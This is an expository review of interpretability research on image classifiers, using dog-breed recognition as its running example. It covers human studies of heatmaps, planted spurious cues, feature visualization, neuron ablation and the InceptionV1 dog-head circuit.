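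In a harder task, participants saw four maps of one photograph, each for a different possible species, and had to pick the correct species. They chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right but 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, they still answered correctly for 53.6 per cent of the wrong predictions. The maps therefore gave some information about which species the network preferred, but little about whether its prediction was correct.

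BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, allows a direct test of whether people can tell maps for rival classes apart. It always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so participants only had to pick the reddest map. They did so half the time when BagNet was right and 30 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when *HIVE* asks them to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the study hid information that some of the tested networks use. The first objection doesn't apply to the Grad-CAM results, because people picked one map out of four instead of rating a vague quality. The second doesn't affect them either, because it concerns networks that compare a photograph with stored image patches.

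Participants still liked explanations. They wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before choosing it over one with explanations for a low-risk use (identifying bird species for science or education), and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Planted backgrounds

Heatmaps might do better at exposing a network that relies on the wrong part of the image altogether. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created this fault by training a ResNet-50 on ten familiar breeds, each with a fixed background. Every beagle appeared in front of a canyon, every Chihuahua in front of blue sky and every Great Pyrenees in front of snow.

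Fifty-four people, most with some experience of machine learning, played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dogs, the network's labels and one of three kinds of gradient-based map, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale. The average ratings were:

| Map | Normal network | Network with planted backgrounds |
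|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (input gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People became suspicious with the first two maps, but with integrated gradients they rated the faulty network slightly above the sound one. Most participants said the faulty network's maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended selling the network.

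Participants were much firmer in rejecting a network trained on random labels. They gave it median ratings of 1 or 2, mostly because its labels were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on labels because they knew these breeds, and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task.

Heatmaps can show that a network relies on the background, though people given such maps may still not act on them. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images with all the dogs in a bamboo forest and all the birds against the sky. The network then classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared with them in training, and its heatmaps marked the background.

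A canyon behind every beagle is also easy to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted subtler cues, such as a small text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background, in the training pictures of a single class. Two hundred people then rated dog-breed networks on the same scale, but the researchers warned only some of them that there might be a planted cue. The median ratings of the faulty networks were:

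| Aid | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It was the only aid that led people to reject the faulty network, and only when they knew there might be something to look for. The researchers conclude that none of the aids works when people don't already suspect the cue. The drop from 4 to 3 suggests the aids raised some doubt, but showing influential training images also lowered the unwarned group's rating of the normal network from 4 to 3.

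Heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, counting anything above 0.75 as high. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, for dog networks that relied on the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. With the blurred background, scores were at most 0.35 even when the network relied on the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues after all, but its evidence is a computed score, so it remains unclear whether people would notice those cues.

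### Predicting the network's answer

Studying a network's heatmaps might help people understand it better even if they can't tell whether a particular label is right. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants across three tasks. Participants studied photographs alongside the network's answers, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers on new photographs without heatmaps.

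The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by their background. After three training sessions, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen no maps. The second task used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. Heatmaps helped less there, with Grad-CAM raising accuracy from 78.6 to 82.4 per cent. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Over all sessions, people did no better with any of the six heatmap methods than with no map.

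This pattern makes sense if heatmaps help mainly when knowing which part of the image a classifier uses is enough to predict its behavior. People can predict most of what a classifier will do once they see that it uses the snow, but seeing that it uses a malamute's face helps them much less. Colin and colleagues found that the methods' failures depended more on how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, than on how faithfully it reflected the network.

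The most recent study of this kind, *VisionLogic* (2025), used the same procedure on huskies and wolves, otters and beavers, and kit foxes and red foxes. It compared methods that explain an answer with visual concepts instead of a plain heatmap. In one comparison, even the best method scored 0.98, where 1 means no better than having no explanation. Newer methods apparently still don't help people with every look-alike pair.

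An earlier study found a modest benefit on an easier task. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each question, they saw 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them. People who also saw heatmaps for those 12 photographs were right 60.7 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent for the others, a barely statistically significant difference.

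Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. Parts that a map can point to, such as ears and legs, made up 84 per cent of the features named by people with maps and 55 per cent of those named by people without. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. Overlooking colour could mislead someone studying dogs, since VGG16 almost never recognised a Rottweiler after a change of colour.

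### Showing the rival breeds

Nearest neighbours failed to help people judge dog predictions, partly because all three neighbours came from the breed the network had predicted. Three malamutes that resemble the dog in the photograph make "malamute" look right, but three Siberian huskies might resemble it just as much.

In their later *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbours") paper, Nguyen and colleagues showed users the most similar photograph from each of the network's five most probable classes, instead of five photographs from its first choice. For a sled dog, these might show a malamute, a Siberian husky, an Eskimo dog and two other breeds. The user can then judge which one the dog resembles most, which is much easier than judging whether it looks like a malamute.

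They tested this with 60 lay people on photographs of birds, half of them misclassified:

| Photographs shown | Right labels accepted, % | Wrong labels accepted, % | Overall accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the first choice | 90.99 | 77.72 | 54.55 |
| One from each of five classes | 79.78 | 50.69 | 64.58 |

People became more sceptical of all labels, but especially of wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong labels more than doubled, from about 13 points to 29. This is better evidence of improved judgement than any of the heatmap results on dogs. However, people still accepted half of the wrong labels, and the study was small, with no group that saw heatmaps and no group that worked without any aid.

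Nobody has tested whether PCNN helps people judge dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested an automated version, in which a second network compares the photograph with its nearest neighbour from each probable class and adjusts the classifier's scores. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on birds from 85.83 to 88.59 per cent, but on Stanford Dogs only from 85.82 to 86.31 per cent. If comparison photographs are less informative for dogs, people may gain less from them too.

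### Is the problem the maps or the people?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped on ImageNet but not on dogs because most people know everyday objects but not breeds. This must be part of the explanation. Someone who knows what a teapot looks like can reject the label "teapot" whatever the map highlights. With confidence scores alone, people accepted right labels more often than wrong ones by 46 points on ImageNet and 17 on dogs, so not knowing the breeds made the task hard even without heatmaps.

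Before each question, participants reported whether they already knew the class, but for dogs this knowledge seemed to make little difference. People with Grad-CAM were right 60.8 per cent of the time for breeds they said they knew and 60.3 per cent for breeds they didn't, and the differences in the other groups were similarly small. This doesn't show how an expert would do, because most people who say they know what a malamute is probably still can't tell it from an Eskimo dog.

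The study also included 11 experts, all machine-learning researchers, who judged only ImageNet photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent, and the six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.67 per cent. Understanding how a heatmap works apparently doesn't make it much more useful, although 11 people are too few to measure the effect.

Two results suggest that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Non-experts learned something from heatmaps of leaves, and lay people judged birds better when the photographs included rival species. People who know little about a subject can evidently use an explanation if it gives them something to compare. An ordinary heatmap for "malamute" doesn't show how the dog would have to differ to be a husky, so an expert would have to supply that from memory.

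A study of breed judges could separate the two explanations. The judges would decide whether a network's "malamute" or "Siberian husky" was right, first without a heatmap, then with one for the chosen breed, and then with a map of the margin between the two breeds. If the main obstacle is that lay people don't know the breeds well enough, ordinary heatmaps should help judges much more than they help lay people. If judges do no better with heatmaps than without them, it is more likely that the maps leave out the information people need.

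## What do individual neurons respond to in pictures of dogs?

A heatmap combines properties that the network still represents separately, as the activations of individual neurons. If one neuron responded to long muzzles and another to tan fur, we could measure how strongly a photograph activated each, and how much each contributed to the margin between two breeds. But the neurons aren't labeled, so researchers first have to work out what each one responds to.

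### Two ways to read a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If the top nine all show dogs' heads, the neuron probably responds to something about dogs' heads. It is hard to tell which feature matters, because the photographs show eyes, a snout and fur together, and often a collar and a lawn as well.

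The other method, feature visualization (also called activation maximization), synthesizes an image. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. A program starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to calculate how the neuron's activation depends on each pixel value, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this step, known as gradient ascent, many times. The final image x* is an approximate solution of

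x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, and R(x), the regularizer, is a penalty that is larger for images unlike photographs.

Without the penalty, gradient ascent easily finds an image that activates the neuron strongly but that nobody can recognise, because there are so many possible images (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*). One regularizer, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses speckle. Another, jitter, shifts the image by a few pixels between steps, so a pattern that activates the neuron only at one exact position gains little. Other regularizers blur the image or compare its patches with patches of real photographs.

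The regularizer also affects how the synthesized image looks, which makes the image harder to interpret. Synthesized images often contained many repeated fragments, so Nguyen and colleagues gave the centre of the image more optimization steps than the edges. If such an image shows a single dog's head in the middle, the extra steps may be the reason, and the neuron might respond just as strongly to six heads.

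### Breed scores and dog faces in early networks

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made the first such images for ImageNet classes, including the dalmatian and the husky. They used a network similar to AlexNet but narrower, maximised the logit of one class at a time, and penalised extreme pixel values. Each image mixed several aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues describe the typical faults of images from this period as ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces.

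Simonyan and colleagues generated images by maximising a class's logit, because lowering the other classes' logits is enough to raise its softmax probability. They also tried maximising the probability, but the class was less visible in the resulting images.

An image synthesized to maximise one breed's logit can fill up with features that a look-alike breed shares. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of this in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Some of the images they synthesized for "grocery store" resembled rows of fruit, and these scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". An image synthesized for "malamute" could likewise score higher for "Siberian husky", and might not show how the two breeds differ.

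In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network very similar to AlexNet. For neurons in the middle of the network, they collected the nine patches of validation images that activated each neuron most. A neuron in the fourth layer responded to dog faces, and neurons in the fifth and last convolutional layer responded to dogs in widely varying poses.

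They also ran the network's operations in reverse to project each activation back onto the pixels. The image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass in the background. A neuron that responds to grass could easily be mistaken for one that responds to dogs if enough of its top photographs happened to contain dogs. The projections need the same caution as Guided Backpropagation, a similar method, because the sharp eyes and noses in them may partly be just edges in the image.

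A more direct test was to cover parts of a photograph with a grey square. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the most active fifth-layer neuron became less active and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. The answer changed to "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. The breed score therefore depended on the face, but the test doesn't show how the network distinguished the Pomeranian from other small fluffy dogs. In another photograph, the most active neuron responded to faces while the class score depended on the dog, so the most active neuron doesn't necessarily determine the answer.

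Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network represents the same part in the same way on different dogs. They covered the same part in pictures of five dogs facing the camera and recorded which activations rose and which fell. The score below measures how much this pattern differed between dogs, so a low score means covering the part had a similar effect on all five.

| Part covered | Fifth layer | Seventh layer (h) |
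|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In the fifth layer, covering eyes and noses had more consistent effects than covering random parts, so the network represents them somewhat similarly across dogs. The difference nearly disappears in h, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds. The table gives little support for this. If h represented a husky's eye differently from a beagle's, the scores for eyes should have risen, but they stayed the same and the score for random parts fell. Perhaps covering any part of a dog has a similar effect by that stage. The test used only five dogs, so it's hard to say more.

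In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found a neuron in another ImageNet network that responds to both human and animal faces. ImageNet has no "face" class, so the network must have learned to detect faces because doing so helps it identify other classes.

### One picture may not be enough

A neuron can respond to several kinds of image, and gradient ascent from random noise tends to produce one of them or a mixture of them all. To separate them, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by the activations they produced in CaffeNet. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from that average. For "bell pepper", this produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. They found such variety in neurons at every layer,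 and more in higher layers. For a dog breed's output neuron, the method would presumably produce separate images of puppies, heads and whole dogs.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched for images that strongly activate a neuron, using a second network to generate them. This keeps the search close to the kinds of images the second network has learned to produce, which constrains the search much more strongly than a penalty on speckle does.

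*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes synthesized images for every channel of InceptionV1. To get more varied images, the researchers also synthesized several at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. The varied images for one neuron included some without eyes and showed that it responds mainly to a fur-like texture, although a single image might suggest that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The single image was therefore misleading about whether the neuron responds to the shape of a head or to the coat on it, a distinction that matters for identifying breeds.

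### Unit 4b:409

InceptionV1 has a better candidate for a dog-head detector, neuron 4b:409, named for its layer and its number within that layer. It responds most strongly to photographs that show dogs' heads. Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the same would be true of a snout detector that covers a large area of the image, or of a detector for fur found only on heads.

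The image synthesized to activate neuron 4b:409 contains a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a head. Adding eyes wouldn't raise the activation of a pure snout detector, and arranging the parts wouldn't raise that of a pure fur detector. Olah concludes that the neuron responds to something more like a whole dog's head.

This is a reasonable inference, but the image shows only what activates the neuron most. A snout alone might produce 70 per cent of the maximum activation, in which case the neuron would often be active without a complete head in view. A more direct test would be to cut up real photographs and record the neuron's activation for the snout alone, the eyes alone, and both in the wrong places.

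Olah's group had studied thousands of InceptionV1's neurons with several techniques, and by 2020 they thought they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 quite well. These included about 80 per cent of the 1,056 neurons in early vision, the first five layers. The rest were in later layers, where breeds become easier to separate, and made up about a quarter of the neurons there. Some neurons in these layers respond to heads facing left or right, and others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

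### One breed or any dog?

All the dog neurons described so far respond to dogs in general or to something broader. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* compares the region where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled, and also finds neurons that match the label "dog" in both AlexNet and a ResNet. A neuron that matches this label well may still prefer some breeds, but it doesn't respond to only one.

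There also seem to be too few dog neurons for each of ImageNet's 118 breeds to have its own. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) examined synthesized images for a layer of 512 neurons and counted around 50 that detect dog-related features, a slightly smaller share than dogs have of ImageNet's classes. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 256 neurons, so at the same rate it would have about 25 for dogs. In layers like these, most breeds can differ only in how strongly they activate shared neurons. The 4,096 entries of AlexNet's h leave more room for neurons specific to one breed.

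A general dog neuron could still help the network choose between breeds. If 4b:409 had an average activation of 4.0 for malamutes and 3.5 for huskies (invented numbers), later layers could use that difference as evidence. A synthesized picture of one generic dog's head would not show it. Averaging the neuron's activation over the 50 validation photographs of each breed would show whether such differences exist, and would take only 5,900 runs of the network.

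### Switching neurons off

Even if a neuron responds to dogs, the network may not rely on it to recognise them. The usual test is ablation, or switching the neuron off and measuring what the network then gets wrong. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated one neuron at a time in versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 that they had trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene.

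Overall accuracy barely changed whichever neuron they removed. Without a neuron that responds to beds, for example, the accuracy of AlexNet trained on Places fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. But the losses in some single classes were large:

| AlexNet trained on | Neuron responds to | Classes that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Beds | Youth hostel (23 points), bedroom (15 points) |
| Places | Waterfalls | Waterfall (50 points), fountain, hot spring |
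| ImageNet | Trade signs on white | Ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |
| ImageNet | Wheels | Classes in which wheels are an important part |

The loss of 50 points comes from the network trained on Places. For more than half the neurons in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron by itself lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The ImageNet examples that Zhou and colleagues describe don't include a dog, so the study doesn't show that any breed depends this heavily on one neuron.

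Removing a general dog-head neuron would probably lower the logits of all 118 breeds. If they all fell about equally, breed accuracy might hardly change, even though the neuron supplied much of the evidence that the animal was a dog. If some fell more than others, many close decisions between breeds could change. As with altered photographs, recording the margins would show whether the logits had fallen evenly.

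Some of the largest single-class losses are also probably luck. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so each photograph changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and at least one of the 1,000 classes will do badly by chance. As a control, the researchers removed random directions, each a mixture of many neurons. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single neurons, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

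Classes usually depended on more than one neuron. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing neurons at random made almost no difference.

The researchers also tested dropout, which AlexNet uses in its two 4,096-neuron layers. When they applied it to the last convolutional layer as well, removing any single neuron from that layer did much less damage to any class, and fewer neurons matched a recognisable concept. This supports the guess that dropout spread the evidence for a breed over many entries of h, although the researchers tested a different layer and used scenes rather than dog breeds.

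### Are selective neurons the important ones?

An earlier study had cast doubt on the whole practice of interpreting neurons that respond to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how far each neuron prefers a single class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

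In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing neurons that were highly selective for a class did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing them did less damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying selective neurons, or synthesizing images that activate them, may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features (such as a dog's head).

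The two studies are compatible because they measure importance differently. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one ImageNet class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the other 999, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly but helps predict the largest loss in any single class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept this but describe the correlation, about 0.22 in size, as relatively weak. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

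Ablation can also understate a neuron's role because, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, other neurons may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from a different experiment, which penalised selectivity during training, that networks don't need to learn selective neurons and that these neurons may be a distraction for researchers. But according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* by Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), that experiment went no further than ResNet-18 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

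Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet task. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random in the early and middle parts of the network, but more damage in the last part, throughout training. Since breeds separate late in the network, selective neurons may matter more for telling breeds apart than the earlier results suggest.

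In any case, the index is a poor measure of whether a neuron distinguishes between breeds. If a neuron has an average activation of 4 for every breed and 0 for everything else, then μ_rest is 117 × 4 / 999 ≈ 0.47, whichever breed is taken as the top class. Its index is therefore 3.53 / 4.47 ≈ 0.79, which is high for a neuron that responds equally, on average, to every breed. Computed over the 118 breeds alone, the index would be 0 for this neuron and 1 for a neuron that responds only to malamutes.

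### Do synthesized images help people predict activations?

If a synthesized image shows what a neuron responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time after studying synthesized images, and 92 per cent after studying real photographs that strongly activate the neuron. With no images to study, they were close to chance.

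The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline. People also did better with photographs when they saw just one example, scoring 73 per cent against 65. People who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't. Choosing neurons that *Feature Visualization* presents as especially interpretable made no significant difference either.

The test was deliberately easy, because one of the two new photographs was among those that activated the neuron most and the other was among those that activated it least. For a dog neuron, one would probably show a dog and the other something different. Someone who had learned only that the neuron responds to dogs would do well without knowing whether it responds to snouts or fur.

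*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthesized images help people understand what activates a neuron. For example, a neuron might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face. Photographs can't easily show which, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, but synthesized images are supposed to separate the two better. Participants compared two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the one that still activated the neuron more. They were right about 67 per cent of the time with synthesized images, 66 to 67 per cent with the alternatives, including photographs, and 60 per cent with nothing to study. Synthesized images therefore had no measurable advantage over the alternatives, even on the kind of question they should be best at.

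*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 answers from people about 767 neurons in nine networks. When shown photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Synthesized images helped less than photographs in every network where they were tested, though they helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one.

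People were much less accurate when the two photographs had less extreme activations. A test on breeds would be of this harder kind, since people would have to predict whether a malamute or a husky activates a dog neuron more.

### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that feature visualization can produce images unrelated to a neuron's ordinary behaviour. They modified InceptionV1 so that visualizing its output neurons produced pictures such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. This works because synthesized images are easy to tell from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. Nobody suspects that ordinary ImageNet networks have been tampered with in this way, but a milder version of the effect might arise in them by accident.

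Researchers compared how the unmodified InceptionV1 processes synthesized images and photographs of the same class. They measured how similar the activations were at each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthesized images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, so the activations for an image synthesized for "malamute" would typically be no more similar to those for photographs of malamutes than to those for photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

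This is a serious problem for using synthesized images of breed output neurons to explain how the network recognises real dogs. It is less clearly a problem for 4b:409, because the check covered only output neurons. For breeds, the check is also too lenient in the last layers, where a synthesized malamute could resemble real malamutes just because it looks like a dog. A stricter check would set the zero point of the similarity scale at the similarity between malamutes and huskies.

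Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what we can infer about a neuron from its highest and lowest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and we know the images that produce these two values. If we predict 5 for every other image, we will never be off by more than 5. Without strong assumptions about the neuron, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a possible neuron with the same extremes for which it is off by at least 5. This holds for neural networks in general. Trained neurons are evidently not the worst case, since people in the study by Borowski and colleagues reached 82 per cent accuracy, but the picture alone can't guarantee a smaller error.

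They recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs. Olah's slides say that the image "confirms" that 4b:409 responds to a combination of parts. By this standard, the image only suggests that hypothesis, but it is a good reason to run the test with cut-up photographs.

Recent work tries to improve the synthesized images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) offers a single method for the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. This would be useful for studying breeds, because the 2023 comparison of nine networks had no synthesized images for transformers, as there was no accepted way to make them. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer address the repeated patterns and artifacts that make older images hard to read. They look for an image that produces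 activations distributed like those from real photographs, and the results are more recognisable across many classes and newer networks.

Matching real activations is a sensible response to the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found, but it has the same drawback as other strong regularizers. If the method pulls every image towards the activations of real dogs, the result will have a dog's eyes and coat whether or not the neuron responds to them. A convincing image of a malamute would then be weak evidence about which of the dog's features the network uses.

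## How are dog detectors built from simpler parts?

Synthesized images and photographs can suggest what neuron 4b:409 responds to, but they don't show how InceptionV1 computes that response. Someone who knows what the neurons in one layer detect can try to work this out from the weights, which determine how the next layer combines those neurons' outputs. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

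### Reading a curve detector

The simplest worked example is a group of ten neurons that detect curves rather than dogs. They are in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, and respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, an article about these neurons alone, explains that they are a good place to start because they are only a couple of convolutional layers deep, so researchers can follow every connection back to the pixels, and because artificial curves are easy to draw for tests.

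The weights between two neurons in neighbouring layers form a small grid, because the later neuron's kernel covers several positions of the earlier neuron's map. For the curve detectors the grid is 5 by 5. Let W_i(d) be the weight from earlier neuron i at offset d from the centre. The later neuron's activation at position p is then

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ_i Σ_d W_i(d) A_i(p + d))

where A_i is the earlier neuron's map and b is the bias. A positive weight in the upper left of the grid means that activity of neuron i up and to the left raises a(p). A negative weight there means that it lowers a(p).

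Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors get most of their input from simpler detectors of curves and lines. When an early curve detector and a full one have the same orientation, the large positive weights between them form an arc that matches the curve the full detector responds to. The full detector is therefore most active when short pieces of curve lie along that arc, each tangent to it. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the full detector's activation. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the detector.

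This reading leaves out many smaller weights, whose role Olah and colleagues don't know. InceptionV1 also computes these connections by first mixing the channels at each position into fewer channels and then applying the 5 by 5 kernel, with a ReLU between the two steps. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together to get their grids, which ignores the ReLU.

The best test of this description was to build curve detectors from it, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did by hand in *Curve Circuits*. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without any training. On artificial curves of many radii and orientations, these neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's do, so the algorithm the researchers read from the weights is enough to produce this behaviour. The comparison can't rule out that InceptionV1's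 neurons also respond to something else. Olah and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, though they would have to be rare or weak.

### Left-facing and right-facing heads

*Zoom In* describes a dog-head circuit that spans four layers of InceptionV1, from 3b to 4c, and includes neuron 4b:409.

Over three of these layers there are two mirrored pathways. One contains neurons that respond to heads facing left, and the other contains matching neurons for heads facing right. At each step, each pathway inhibits the other through negative weights. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Let L and R be the activations of the left-facing and right-facing detectors in one layer, and let the weights between the pathways be −1. In the next layer,

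L′ = max(0, L − R) and R′ = max(0, R − L)

If a photograph gives L = 5 and R = 2, the next layer has L′ = 3 and R′ = 0, so only the value for "left" is still above zero.

Neurons further along the pathways respond to a head with a neck. Their grids of weights show where the head has to be. A neuron for heads facing one direction gets positive input from head detectors only on the side of the neck where such a head would be, so a head on the wrong side contributes nothing.

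In the last step, some neurons get positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. In the simplified version, such a neuron computes L′ + R′, which equals the absolute difference between L and R. This is 3 for both the dog above and its mirror image, but 0 when L and R are equal. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The real neurons are less strict than the formula because the parts of a head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes, which may be how a dog facing the camera activates them.

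In the grids for this last step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. The final neuron responds to heads facing either way, but its response still depends fairly strongly on where the snout is.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because a neuron could ignore pose more simply by adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout regardless of their arrangement. If InceptionV1 worked that way, its dog-head neurons would respond to a jumble of parts.

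### How good is the evidence?

Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, and recommend them as a general toolkit. They applied only some of them to dog heads:

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dog-head neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized image | A curve | Parts of a dog's head, in an impossible geometry |
| Photographs with high activation | Curves in the expected orientation | Dogs' heads |
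| Artificial test images | Drawn curves of many kinds | Proposed (heads rendered from a 3D model), no result given |
| Rotating the photographs | The next detector in the family takes over | No result given |
| Weights from earlier features | Tangent curves excite, opposed curves inhibit | Mirrored pathways and their union |
| Use by later features | Circles, spirals, 3D curvature | Shown inside the circuit, not beyond it |
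| Handwritten replacement | Built, and similar to the original | None |

They consider the first two rows together already quite a strong argument. That seems generous, given how poorly synthesized images did in later tests. The weights are better evidence, because a detector of snouts alone would not depend on a neck being on the correct side. But interpreting the weights requires correct names for the earlier neurons, and most of those names also rest on the first two rows.

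*Zoom In* sets a demanding standard for such claims. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. Olah and colleagues left this test of the dog-head circuit to a future article, which apparently never came out. The series index at Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, lists nine articles, none about dog heads.

Olah's tutorial slides briefly mention the experiment. One slide reports that removing the right-facing detector of heads with necks causes animals facing right to be misclassified. The proposed mechanism predicts this error, which would not be expected if the neuron detected dogs in general. However, the slide gives no numbers and doesn't list the wrong labels. The labels matter because if a right-facing malamute was misclassified as a husky, rather than as something other than a dog, the detector would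 be supplying evidence about breed as well as about the presence of a dog.

There is also little evidence that other networks contain the same circuit. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They report no similar comparison for dog-head detectors.

### Where the trace stops

The published circuit ends with a detector for dogs' heads. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, two small, wiry breeds that differ mainly in their ears, which fold over on the Norfolk and stand up on the Norwich. Nothing in the circuit would help tell them apart, because both breeds have heads, necks and snouts, and both can face left or right.

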